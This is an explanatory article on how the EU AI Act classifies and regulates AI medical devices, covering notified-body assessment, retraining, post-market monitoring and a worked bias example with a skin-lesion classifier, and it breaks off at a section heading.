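# AI medical devices as high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

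## When does the EU AI Act treat a medical device as high-risk?

In the European Union, a medical device that contains artificial intelligence (AI) is subject to both device law and the AI Act. Device law consists of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on medical devices (the MDR) and Regulation (EU) 2017/746 on in vitro diagnostic medical devices (the IVDR), which covers tests on blood, tissue and other samples from the body. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a general law on AI in all sectors, and most of its duties apply to systems it classifies as "high-risk".

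The EU AI Act treats most AI medical devices as high-risk. As a working rule, if a device needs certification from an outside assessor (a notified body) before it can go on sale, the AI in it is high-risk. From 2 August 2028, the date that the European Parliament and national governments agreed in 2026, its manufacturer will have to meet the Act's requirements as well as device law. The high-risk label doesn't change the device's own risk class, so a class IIa device with high-risk AI stays in class IIa.

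### Device classes, notified bodies and the CE mark

The MDR covers instruments, implants, software and other articles that a manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. The intended purpose is the one the manufacturer states in the label, instructions and advertising. For example, a wristband sold for counting steps becomes a medical device if the manufacturer sells it to detect an irregular heartbeat.

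The MDR has four risk classes. Wheelchairs are in class I, hearing aids in IIa, infusion pumps in IIb and pacemakers in III. The IVDR has its own four, from class A (general laboratory instruments, specimen containers) to class D (for example, tests that screen donated blood for HIV).

A manufacturer may not sell a device until a conformity assessment has shown that it meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the device and can sell it throughout the EU. In the lowest class, the manufacturer usually does the assessment alone and signs a declaration. In higher classes, a notified body must take part. Notified bodies are independent organisations that a member state has designated to assess devices, and many are private companies such as TÜV SÜD. They audit the manufacturer's quality system, review the technical file and issue the certificate.

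### The test in Article 6(1)

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply only to an "AI system", so a manufacturer first has to determine whether its software is one. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Inference is usually the deciding criterion. A neural network trained on thousands of scans meets it, but a monitor that sounds an alarm whenever the pulse passes a preprogrammed number does not. Adapting after deployment is optional, so a model that the manufacturer froze before release also counts.

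Article 6(1) then sets two conditions, and an AI system has to meet both:

1. The AI system is itself a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU product laws in Annex I of the AI Act. The MDR and the IVDR are both on that list.
2. That product must undergo third-party conformity assessment under the law in question. For a medical device this means a notified body.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), a non-binding consultation text, explain that the Act uses both conditions to cover AI that affects the safety of regulated products while sparing low-risk ones. The first condition alone would make all AI software that qualifies as a device high-risk, including class I apps whose makers certify themselves, and the second alone would include trivial AI features in heavily regulated machines.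 The Commission gives AI that recommends music in a connected toy as one example of a harmless component. By the same reasoning, a feature that picks music for a patient in an MRI scanner would not be high-risk, although the scanner itself needs assessment by a notified body.

Lawmakers relied on the risk ranking already in each sector's law instead of creating a new one for the AI Act. This is why a medical device's class affects whether the Act treats it as high-risk, but high-risk status under the Act does not affect the device's class.

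Whether AI counts as the product or as a component depends on what the manufacturer sells. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports examples of both from Nils Lölfing, a lawyer at Bird & Bird. An algorithm that analyses scans to flag disease is a device in its own right. AI that regulates dosing in an infusion pump or controls a surgical robot is a safety component of the hardware.

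### How the 2026 amendment changed "safety component"

Under the original AI Act, a component was a safety component if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangered the health and safety of people or property. The 2026 AI Act amendment kept both criteria but narrowed the first. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. In the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the Official Journal of the European Union published in July 2026, lawmakers explain that the old wording was unclear and could extend the high-risk category further than the risks justified.

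They also added three paragraphs to Article 6, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under paragraph 1a, AI that serves only non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component. But paragraph 1b makes such a system a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. Under paragraph 1c, a product no longer meets the second condition if it needs outside assessment solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals.

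For medical devices the change probably matters little. Stand-alone diagnostic software is itself the product, so it never had to be a safety component to count as high-risk. Embedded AI can avoid being classed as a safety component only if paragraph 1b permits it, which is hard to achieve in a machine that touches patients. Describing an AI feature in an infusion pump as mere optimisation of drug use would not help the manufacturer if a fault in the feature could cause an overdose. The European Commission had already reasoned this way in its draft, which still quotes the old definition. The draft treats AI that tunes a household gas appliance for efficiency as a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide.

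### Sections A and B of Annex I

Annex I has two sections. They make no difference to the test, only to what follows once a system has met it.

Section A contains laws that follow the EU's common template for product rules, including the MDR, the IVDR and the laws on toys and lifts. High-risk AI in these products must meet the AI Act's requirements directly. Section B contains laws for sectors such as cars and aviation. AI in a car can also be high-risk under Article 6(1), but only a few of the AI Act's articles apply to it. The substantive requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight, apply to carmakers only when the EU writes them into the car legislation. Medical devices are in Section A, but the Commission has proposed moving them to Section B.

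### The joint guidance and its table of classes

The most detailed official account of how the test works for devices is a set of questions and answers from June 2025. Two groups of member-state representatives endorsed it, the Medical Device Coordination Group (as MDCG 2025-6) and the Artificial Intelligence Board (as AIB 2025-1). The MDCG (2025) and the Board state that it is not a Commission document and is not legally binding, and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give binding interpretations of the law. The 2026 amendment made some details of the guidance out of date, including the starting date of August 2027, but it kept the two conditions, so the table of device classes is still correct.

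| Type of device | Notified body involved? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I, if not sterile, not measuring and not a reusable surgical instrument | No | No |
| MDR class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
| MDR class IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| MDR Annex XVI products (no medical purpose, e.g. cosmetic lasers) | Yes, except non-invasive products in class I | Yes, with the same exception |
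| IVDR class A, non-sterile | No | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
| Devices that a health institution makes for its own use | No | No |

The table covers only the second condition. It applies only if the AI is the device or a safety component of it, so the music feature in the MRI scanner would not become high-risk just because the scanner is in a "yes" row.

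The result in the second row is slightly odd because the notified body examines only the sterility aspects of a sterile class I device, or only the measurement aspects of a measuring device, and the manufacturer is responsible for the rest. The guidance still treats AI in such a device as high-risk because a notified body is involved. The new paragraph 1c provides no exception here, since sterility is a matter of health.

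Lawyers disagree about whether ordinary class I software is high-risk. Under the European Commission's draft, AI in products such as toys is high-risk even where the maker may skip the notified body by following official technical standards. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), concludes from this that self-certification cannot keep class I device software out of the high-risk category either. That seems wrong, because the Commission's rule covers self-certification that depends on applying the standards, and the firm itself notes that device law has no such condition. The joint guidance places ordinary class I devices outside the high-risk category, and Lölfing reads the law the same way.

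The last row covers in-house devices. Article 5(5) of each device regulation lets a hospital make and use its own devices without a notified body if, among other requirements, it does not pass them on to another organisation and no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. Because no notified body is involved, AI in such a device does not meet the second condition, however risky its task. The MDCG and the Board have promised further guidance on in-house AI because of its "inherent possible risks".

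### Rule 11 and the chest X-ray example

Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR determines the device class of software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. Software that monitors physiological processes is also in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

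Very little diagnostic or treatment software can stay in class I under this wording, because informing such a decision is enough for IIa even when the stakes are low. The MDCG and the Board accordingly expect most AI medical devices to be in class IIa, or class B under the IVDR, or higher. (Software that drives a piece of hardware takes the class of that hardware, so the AI in an infusion pump follows the pump.)

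One example of a device to classify under the Act is a program that checks chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax. When it detects a possible case, it flags the image and moves it to the top of the radiologist's reading list.

The manufacturer's stated purpose is to help clinicians find suspected pneumothorax and deal with it sooner. That is a diagnostic purpose, so the program is a medical device. Reordering a list serves that purpose because the order is based on suspected disease and clinicians act on it. The program relies on a neural network that learned from labelled X-rays, so it is an AI system. The company sells it as software with its own purpose, so the program is itself the product and meets the first condition whether or not it is also a safety component.

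Rule 11 then puts it in class IIa or higher. Class IIb is most likely, because a severe pneumothorax can kill and treatment often involves inserting a tube through the chest wall. The MDCG's guidance on software, MDCG 2019-11, considers how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output influences the decision. In a critical situation, it puts software that guides the next step of care in class IIb and software that makes the diagnosis itself in class III. Software that flags an image for a radiologist who will read it anyway fits the class IIb description better. A version that reported on X-rays with no radiologist involved could reach class III.

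The manufacturer and its notified body may well disagree about the program's class, since the class affects how closely the notified body examines the product. But classes IIa, IIb and III all require a notified body, so the program meets the AI Act's second condition whichever class applies, and is a high-risk AI system.

An app that uses AI to predict fertile days for women who want to conceive is a medical device because the MDR expressly includes products that support conception. But it neither informs a decision about diagnosis or treatment nor monitors anything in the sense of Rule 11, and MDCG 2019-11 gives an app of this kind as its example of class I software. The manufacturer can certify it without a third party, so the AI is not high-risk. If the manufacturer sold the same algorithm as a contraceptive, another rule would put it in class IIb and the AI would become high-risk.

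The X-ray program could also avoid the high-risk label if a hospital's own engineers wrote it for use on its own wards and met the conditions of Article 5(5), though patients would face the same risk if it missed a lung problem. Neither product would be fully exempt from the AI Act, however. OpenRegulatory, a supplier of compliance templates, points out in *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) that the bans on certain AI practices, the duty to support AI literacy among staff and, for some systems, transparency duties can apply without the high-risk label.

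### When Annex III catches health software

Under Article 6(2), an AI system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, whether or not a notified body is involved. Medical devices as such are not on the list. According to Osborne Clarke, the entries that concern health companies most are the triage of emergency patients, the pricing of life and health insurance, and the sorting of people by sensitive traits that software infers from biometric data. An example of the last in the Commission's draft is a system that records how patients walk and assigns them to early or advanced stages of a disease. The triage entry does not cover tools for managing medical appointments.

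Some products fit both routes. For example, an AI system that ranks patients in an emergency department can be both a medical device and an entry in Annex III. In their joint guidance, the MDCG and the Board hold that Annex I alone should prevail. Osborne Clarke reads the Commission's draft as applying both routes at once, which could add duties such as registration, but the passage Eglovitch quotes from the draft places triage systems that meet Article 6(1) under that provision and Annex I. The 2026 amendment partly settled the question. According to its recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, a provider whose system falls under both routes follows the product law's conformity assessment procedure, so the triage device goes to its notified body under the MDR.

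Annex III matters more for software that Article 6(1) does not cover. A tool that orders the emergency queue without any clinical assessment may not be a medical device, but the Commission's draft still lists it as high-risk. A triage tool that a hospital builds for itself could also be high-risk under Annex III. The joint guidance calls in-house AI devices "not high-risk" without qualification, but the only reason it gives is that no notified body is involved. OpenRegulatory more carefully limits that answer to Article 6(1). A hospital that writes its own emergency triage software would therefore be unwise to rely on the last row of the table.

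## How does one notified body check a device against both laws?

A high-risk AI medical device goes through a single conformity assessment. The manufacturer follows the MDR or IVDR procedure for the device's class, and its notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of that procedure. The manufacturer ends up with one technical file, one declaration of conformity and one CE mark.

The procedure is fairly clear, but it is uncertain whether enough notified bodies will have permission to carry it out by August 2028, because the 2026 amendment requires them to apply for a second designation, under the AI Act.

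### What Article 43(3) adds to the device procedure

Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the provider (called the manufacturer in device law) of a high-risk system in a Section A product follows the conformity assessment procedure in that product's own law. The requirements in Articles 8 to 15, such as those on data, logging and human oversight, become part of that assessment. The MDCG and the Board confirm in their answer to Question 27 of the joint guidance that the MDR or IVDR determines the procedure. A class IIb program therefore goes through the usual class IIb assessment, in which the notified body also checks the AI Act's requirements. For most AI that is high-risk only under Annex III, the provider checks its own compliance without a notified body.

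Article 43(3) also applies parts of Annex VII, which is the AI Act's own procedure for assessment by a notified body. The European Commission's *Annex VII*, a page in its online edition of the Act, has the full wording. For medical devices, these are the points that count:

| Point of Annex VII | What the notified body can do |
|---|---|
| 3 | Assess the quality management system, and decide whether an intended change to it calls for a reassessment |
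| 4.3 | Examine the full training, validation and testing data, as far as its task requires, if appropriate by remote access |
| 4.4 | Ask for more evidence or more tests, and run its own tests if the manufacturer's are not good enough |
| 4.5 | Get access to the model and its parameters, on a reasoned request and only after all other reasonable means have failed |
| 4.6, fifth paragraph | Refuse because of poor training data, giving specific reasons; the manufacturer must then retrain the system before it applies again |
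| 5 | Visit the premises where the manufacturer designs and tests the system, and audit it periodically |

Points 3 and 5 are new. The European Commission's *Article 43* page still shows the older wording, which has only the four points on data, tests, model access and retraining. The Commission's first proposal for the 2026 amendment would have removed those four. BSI (2026), a certification group with its own notified body, objected that biased or incomplete data could then go unnoticed in products that affect people's health. Lawmakers kept the four points and added the other two, so the list in the joint guidance's answer to Question 28 is now incomplete.

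Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from the European association of medical device notified bodies, also lists access to source code among the new powers. That seems to be a mistake, because the article it cites, Article 74(13), gives this power to market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that police products already on sale.

The rest of Annex VII does not apply to devices, including the rule under which a notified body issues a separate AI Act certificate. But point 5 allows extra tests during audits only on systems that have this certificate, so, read literally, it would never allow them on a medical device.

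### The chest X-ray program, from quality system to CE mark

The company behind the chest X-ray program, which is probably in class IIb, already needs a quality management system under the MDR, meaning written procedures for things such as design, risk management and complaints. Article 17 of the AI Act also requires one, covering at least thirteen aspects. The company can add the missing parts to its existing system, for example a procedure for collecting and labelling X-rays. By 1 August 2027, the Commission has to publish guidelines on merging the two.

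The company also keeps a single technical file, as Article 11(2) requires. The MDR part describes the software, its risks and the clinical evidence. The AI Act part adds the main design choices, the computing resources used for training, where the X-rays came from and how the model performed in tests. Under the 2026 amendment, small and mid-sized companies can use a simplified form for the AI part, and notified bodies must accept it.

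The notified body then audits the quality system and reviews technical documentation, but it may not review this program's file. Before it issues a certificate, device law requires it to examine at least one representative device from each group of similar devices in class IIb, and from each broader category in class IIa. The MDCG and the Board state in their answer to Question 13 that the same sampling rules apply to high-risk AI. If the X-ray program is the company's only product, the notified body will examine its file. If the company sells several similar programs, this one could go on sale before anyone outside the company has looked at its training data.

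If the notified body picks this program and the file leaves doubts about the data, it can ask to see the X-rays. These are health data, so the company and the notified body need a data protection agreement and a secure connection, which Team-NB expects to be demanding for both. The notified body also needs independent X-rays if it wants to run its own tests. Team-NB warned that the European Health Data Space, a planned system for sharing health data, would not be fully in place in time. The delay to August 2028 doesn't solve this, because most of the rules on reusing health data apply only from March 2029.

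If the notified body finds, for instance, that the training set contains too few images from portable X-ray machines, it can refuse certification. The company would have to retrain the model before applying again.

If the program passes the assessment, the company signs one EU declaration of conformity for both laws, as Article 47 of the AI Act provides, and attaches one CE mark with the notified body's number. It registers the program in Eudamed, the EU's database of medical devices. The AI Act has its own database, but the high-risk systems that must be registered there are those listed in Annex III, which does not include the X-ray program. An emergency triage device might have to be registered in both databases, since the 2026 amendment settled only which assessment procedure such a device follows.

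### Monitoring and incident reports

Both laws require the manufacturer to monitor the program after sale, and one plan can cover both. The MDCG and the Board identify one major change from device law, which is that the manufacturer must also monitor, where relevant, how its AI interacts with other AI systems. For example, the X-ray program might share a reading list with a second program that flags strokes, and each could push the other's urgent cases down the list. The AI Act also requires hospitals to monitor the program in use and inform the manufacturer of problems. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. It now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a voluntary template.

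Team-NB feared that companies would have to report the same incident twice, to separate systems that each held only part of the information. Article 73(10) of the AI Act prevents most of this double reporting. If the program misses a collapsed lung and the patient suffers serious harm, the company reports it only under the MDR, within 15 days, or sooner if the patient has died. For medical devices, the AI Act requires a report only when an incident breaches EU law that protects fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination.

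Some events could still lead to two reports. If the program missed collapsed lungs much more often in one ethnic group, and patients came to harm, the company might have to report the harm under the MDR and the discrimination under the AI Act. Team-NB asks that the databases at least exchange such information automatically.

### What happens when the company retrains the model?

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose.

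Under device law, the manufacturer needs its notified body's approval for changes that could affect the safety or performance of a certified device. The term "significant change" comes from device law's transitional rules, which let a device stay on sale under older law only if its design doesn't change significantly. Team-NB points out that device law doesn't define the term and that companies and authorities have argued over it. Team-NB also reads recital 177 of the AI Act as making "significant change" equivalent to "substantial modification". But that recital concerns how the AI Act itself uses "significant change", and the MDCG and the Board call substantial modification an "autonomous concept" of the AI Act. A manufacturer should therefore check each change against both laws.

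If a manufacturer plans changes in advance, it describes them in the technical file, along with the performance it expects and how it will test each new version. The notified body assesses this plan at the start. According to the joint guidance, a later change within the plan is not a substantial modification under the AI Act or a change to the certified device under the MDR.

For the X-ray program, the plan might allow the company to retrain the model once a year on new X-rays of adults, keeping the same type of network and the same purpose. Each new version would have to find at least as many collapsed lungs as the old one on a fixed set of test images, with no more false alarms. It would have to meet both conditions for men, for women and for every age group.

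If a retrained version passes the tests in the plan, the company records the results and releases the version without a new assessment. The notified body can check at its next audit whether the company followed the plan. A version that fails the tests can't be released under the plan.

If the company instead retrains the model on X-rays of children to sell the program to children's hospitals, the intended purpose changes, and the program needs a new conformity assessment however well the model performs. A switch to a new type of network for the same adult patients is harder to judge. It is outside the plan, but it is a substantial modification only if it affects compliance, for instance with the accuracy requirement. The company would have to discuss the switch with its notified body either way.

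It is somewhat unclear whether planned retraining counts as a substantial modification for a model like this one, which doesn't learn while in use. Article 43(4) mentions planned changes only for systems that "continue to learn" after release. But the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) has no such limit, so a planned update to this kind of model shouldn't count as one.

Retraining also matters for programs already on sale when the AI Act's requirements start to apply. According to the recitals of the 2026 amendment, in the Official Journal of the European Union, a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without AI Act certification unless its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment does not specify whether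 yearly retraining counts as a significant design change when a notified body has approved the retraining plan only under device law.

### Does the joint guidance do more than repeat the law?

The medical technology association BVMed and other German industry associations complained to the German economy ministry that the joint guidance mostly repeats passages from the regulations without interpreting them. Their letter, *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der EU-Kommission zu Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen* (2025), lists changes to devices and clinical studies among the issues that the guidance leaves unclear.

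The criticism is about half right on changes. Asked whether the two laws will use the same test for changes, the MDCG and the Board restate the AI Act's definition and refer to guidelines that the Commission has yet to write. They give no example of a substantial modification. But they do interpret the law when they say that a planned change doesn't count as a change under the MDR, which is useful because the AI Act doesn't address the point. They also reason that the law treats each unit separately, so units sold after the starting date would have to comply even if the model was already on sale, but lawmakers chose the opposite rule in 2026.

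The criticism is stronger on clinical studies. Manufacturers often need to try a device on patients before they can certify it, and the MDR has a procedure for this. BVMed feared that the AI Act would treat such a trial as putting the system into service, which would require the certification that the trial was meant to support. The MDCG and the Board had already said in the guidance that a clinical study counts as "real-world testing", which Article 60 of the AI Act permits. Their conclusion was sensible, but it had a weak legal basis because Article 60 at the time covered only systems listed in Annex III, which leaves out most medical devices.

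The 2026 amendment extended Article 60 to Section A products but didn't merge its procedure with the MDR's procedure for clinical studies. Article 60 has its own conditions, including a testing plan that the market surveillance authority must approve, and the amendment doesn't specify whether approval of a clinical study under the MDR is enough. A company that wants to test the X-ray program on patients should ask the national authorities before it starts.

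The guidance's answers on monitoring after sale also don't explain the rule in Article 73(10), although that rule would have addressed Team-NB's main concern about duplicate incident reports.

### Do notified bodies need a new designation?

A notified body can assess only the products for which a member state has designated it. In April 2025, Team-NB described two ways a notified body could add AI to the products it assesses. It could apply for full designation under the AI Act, or the authorities could check its AI skills as part of its existing device designation, using the current codes for medical software. Team-NB preferred the second option because it was faster, but was concerned that some officials wanted to rule it out.

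The 2026 amendment temporarily allows notified bodies with a medical device designation to assess high-risk AI, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. They qualify only if the authorities have already checked them against four paragraphs of Article 31, which BSI summarises as independence, impartiality, integrity and competent staff.

The staff competence requirement is the difficult one. Under Article 31(11), a notified body must always have enough staff who know the relevant types of AI, data and data computing, and the Act's requirements. BSI notes that authorities assessed MDR notified bodies on their ability to examine medical devices before the AI Act existed. Team-NB pointed out in 2025 that notified bodies had been assessing AI in medical software for years. That experience is a good reason to expect them to pass, but it isn't sufficient alone, because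 the amendment requires evidence from the existing notification.

The dates don't fit together well either. Recital 18 of the amendment says the temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end in January 2028, about six months before the AI Act's requirements start to apply to devices. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for notified bodies to apply but no end date for the power. A notified body that applied in time and is still waiting for a decision could therefore argue that it may keep using the power. It would help if the Commission clarified this, because a manufacturer that wants a certificate in the summer of 2028 needs to know who can issue it.

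The new designation will cover only specific types of AI. Annex XIV, which the amendment added, lists codes for the product law and for the technology. To assess the X-ray program, a notified body would need AIP 0111, for AI under the MDR, and AIH 0204, for machine learning on images and video. It would need a different technology code to assess a program that drafts radiology reports with generative AI.

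To reduce paperwork, lawmakers let a notified body designated under both the MDR and the IVDR apply only once for designation under the AI Act and reuse documents from its earlier designations. They also created a single application for device and AI designation, but only where the product law provides for one. BSI points out that the MDR doesn't, because its Article 38(2) ties an application to activities under that regulation. BSI wants the authorities to treat AI designation as an extension of scope and to examine only the new skills.

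### Will there be enough of them by August 2028?

The EU had 53 notified bodies for medical devices and in vitro diagnostics in early 2026, according to a survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) and its partners. BVMed's position paper *Simplification* (October 2025) counted 51 under the MDR and noted that almost all could assess medical software. So the EU has plenty of notified bodies that know this kind of product, but it is unclear how many will have an AI Act designation in time.

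In October 2025, Team-NB warned that a shortage could "massively hinder" the AI Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). After lawmakers agreed on the 2026 amendment, it warned that device notified bodies might have to get a completely new designation. The final text largely confirms this, since they must all apply if they want to keep assessing high-risk AI.

Team-NB worries more about time, because it expects that designation can begin only in early 2027, once the EU and the member states have adopted the necessary rules. That would leave about a year and a half for authorities to designate the notified bodies and for those bodies to assess the devices before August 2028. Team-NB predicts bottlenecks towards the deadline and a "failed implementation" for medical devices if policy doesn't change. Its members would benefit from a simpler process, so some skepticism is reasonable. But few notified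 bodies had been designated when the MDR took effect, which led to a long queue for certificates. Medical Device Network quotes an interviewee who also sees the designation process, more than the notified bodies themselves, as the main problem.

The exemption for models already on sale should ease the pressure on notified bodies. Companies with an unchanged product won't need an AI Act assessment in 2028, so the first assessments will mainly cover new and redesigned devices.

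Late harmonised standards slow each assessment. European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal lists a standard, a manufacturer that follows it can presume that its device meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A joint committee of two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards for the AI Act. In July 2026 lawmakers gave the standards' late arrival as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, and told the Commission to request further standards that cover the AI Act and product law together.

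Manufacturers can comply without harmonised standards by showing that their methods match the state of the art. The notified body then has to judge those methods case by case, which Team-NB expects to raise costs for both manufacturers and notified bodies. BVMed points out that missing standards also affect class I devices, which normally need no notified body. If such a device is high-risk because it uses biometric data in a way listed in Annex III, its manufacturer can certify it without a notified body only by applying harmonised standards or common specifications, the Commission's substitute for them. While neither exists, the manufacturer has to find a notified body.

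## What does the AI Act require beyond device law and international good practice?

The AI Act's requirements for a high-risk device are mainly in Articles 9 to 15. Device law already requires much of the same content, including risk management, clear instructions and monitoring after sale. The Act adds rules on training data, fundamental rights, automatic logs and human oversight, and it also gives hospitals duties. An international text called Good Machine Learning Practice (GMLP) covers some of the same topics. It is more precise than the Act about how to test a model, but no company has to follow it.

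### GMLP and its ten principles

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) first set out GMLP as ten principles in October 2021. The MHRA published them as *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021). The three regulators named the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) as one of the bodies that could develop the principles further.

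The IMDRF is a voluntary group of regulators that writes shared guidance. The EU has a seat on its management committee, along with the US, Canada, Japan and others. Officials from the FDA and the MHRA chair its working group on AI, according to the IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled* page. The forum adopted its own version of the principles in January 2025, which Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, call "practically identical" to the 2021 text. In short, the IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) asks developers to:

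1. understand the device's intended purpose and its place in clinical work, and involve experts from several fields throughout its life
2. follow good practice in software engineering, device design and security
3. use data that represent the intended patients, for example in age, sex, race, ethnicity and medical condition
4. keep the test data independent of the training data
5. choose a suitable reference standard, meaning the "correct answers" for judging the model
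6. fit the model to the available data and the intended purpose, and guard against known risks such as overfitting (learning quirks of the training data that don't hold for new patients)
7. assess how clinicians and the AI perform together, not just the device alone
8. test the device under clinically relevant conditions
9. give users clear information, including known limitations and performance for relevant groups
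10. monitor the model in use and manage the risks of retraining it.

These principles already appear in EU guidance. In the joint guidance, the MDCG and the Board repeat most of principle 3 almost word for word when they explain what data a manufacturer needs, but they do not name the IMDRF.

### The three texts compared

The table compares the AI Act with the MDR and GMLP. The European Commission's online edition of the Act has the amended text of *Article 9*, *Article 10*, *Article 12*, *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 15*. Numbers in the last column refer to the GMLP principles.

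| Subject | AI Act | MDR | GMLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Continuous process for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (Article 9) | Continuous process for risks to health and safety | Methodical risk management (2), with clinical benefits and risks well understood (6) |
| Training and test data | Relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors (Article 10) | Sound clinical data that fit the intended use; no specific rules on training data | Representative samples of adequate size (3), independent test data (4), suitable reference standard (5) |
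| Bias | Look for harmful or discriminatory bias, then prevent or reduce it (Article 10) | No specific rule for AI; clinical evidence may reveal it | Find groups for which the model does worse (3), control bias after retraining (10) |
| Human oversight | People must be able to understand, overrule and stop the system (Article 14) | No separate rule; manufacturers must reduce errors in use | Test the clinician and the AI together, including overreliance (7) |
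| Information for users | Accuracy, limitations, oversight measures, planned changes (Article 13) | Purpose, performance, remaining risks, any special training | Performance for relevant groups, data used, limitations, updates (9) |
| Logging | Automatic logs over the system's lifetime (Article 12) | No general duty; identifiers trace the product, not its outputs | No specific principle; traceable design decisions (2) |
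| Accuracy and cybersecurity | Appropriate levels, with protection against attacks on data and models (Article 15) | Reliable performance and IT security | Sound testing (8) and cybersecurity (2) |
| Monitoring after sale | Monitoring plan that covers interaction with other AI where relevant (Article 72) | Monitoring system in proportion to the device's risk | Monitoring in real-world use, with a focus on risk (10) |

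The MDR mainly requires that the finished device be safe and perform as claimed. The AI Act also regulates how the manufacturer built it, including where the data came from, how people labelled them and what the manufacturer assumed the data measured. A good notified body may already ask about these things when it reviews clinical evidence, so the practical gap is probably smaller than the table suggests. The manufacturer can also handle the Act's risk management within its existing MDR procedures.

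Article 15 requires the manufacturer to state in the instructions how accurate the system is and by what measure, but it sets no minimum accuracy. A cancer detector, for example, doesn't have to find 90% of cancers. Article 9 requires the manufacturer to choose the measures and thresholds before testing the system. Whether the results are good enough for patients still depends largely on the benefit-risk assessment under the MDR.

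The joint guidance seems to go further than the law on explanations. The MDCG and the Board call explainability a binding obligation and write that deployers (hospitals and other professional users) must be able to understand the "logic" of the AI. Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately, but the instructions must cover the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A neural network that gives a reliable risk score without reasons could therefore comply if the doctor knows what the score means and when not to trust it. GMLP similarly recommends providing the basis of an output "to the extent possible".

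### A skin-lesion classifier trained mostly on light skin

Suppose a company wants to sell doctors a program that examines photos of moles and flags possible melanoma. The program is intended for all adults, but 95% of its training photos show light skin. The test set has 190 melanomas on light skin and 10 on dark skin, and the program finds 176 of the 190 and 5 of the 10. Its overall detection rate is 90.5%, but its rate on dark skin is only 50%. With just ten cases, the true rate for dark skin could plausibly be anywhere between about 20% and 80%.

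The MDR requires clinical evidence that the program works as claimed, but it has no rule about the training photos. The MDCG and the Board explain that the clinical evidence must represent the intended use. A careful notified body could object that ten melanomas can't support a claim about all adults, but another might accept the overall figure because the MDR doesn't specifically require separate results by skin colour.

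Article 10 of the AI Act requires the company to look for biases that are likely to affect people's health or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It would find one here and have to take measures against it. The photos must also be sufficiently representative of the intended patients, which is hard to argue when almost all the photos show light skin.

A warning in the instructions would probably not be enough, because Article 9 requires the company to first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. If the company can get more photos of dark skin, it should retrain the program. It must also report performance for specific groups "when appropriate", as it clearly is here. If the company does none of this, the notified body can refuse certification because of the poor training data.

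To measure the bias, the company has to know which photos show dark skin. Photos of moles are health data, and a label for ethnic origin would be sensitive too, so EU privacy law restricts the use of both. *Article 4a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a 2026 rule, lets companies use such data to detect and correct bias in high-risk AI if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must delete the data no later than when they have corrected the bias, and may not give other parties access to it. Read literally, this would exclude the notified body, even though it has the power to examine the full data sets. A company with the patients' explicit consent probably doesn't need Article 4a, but others would benefit from clarification.

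GMLP is the only one of the three texts that names race and ethnicity as characteristics to cover in the data. It also recommends adequate sample sizes and checks, both at the start and over time, for groups in which the model does worse. The IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026) adds that companies that can't reasonably get enough data on a group should tell users about the gap and take measures such as extra validation at the hospital or cautious labelling. Synthetic data may help with training, but the IMDRF considers it uncertain whether they can replace data from real patients in validation. Digitally darkened photos of light skin would therefore not be convincing proof that the program works on dark skin.

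None of the texts sets a minimum number of photos or a maximum gap between groups. The company could also narrow the program's intended purpose to people with light skin, which would make its data more representative in the legal sense because Article 10 ties representativeness to that purpose. But patients with dark skin would then have no program intended for them, and some doctors would use this one on them anyway. The company would have to plan for that, since Article 9 also covers foreseeable misuse.

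### Where GMLP is more specific

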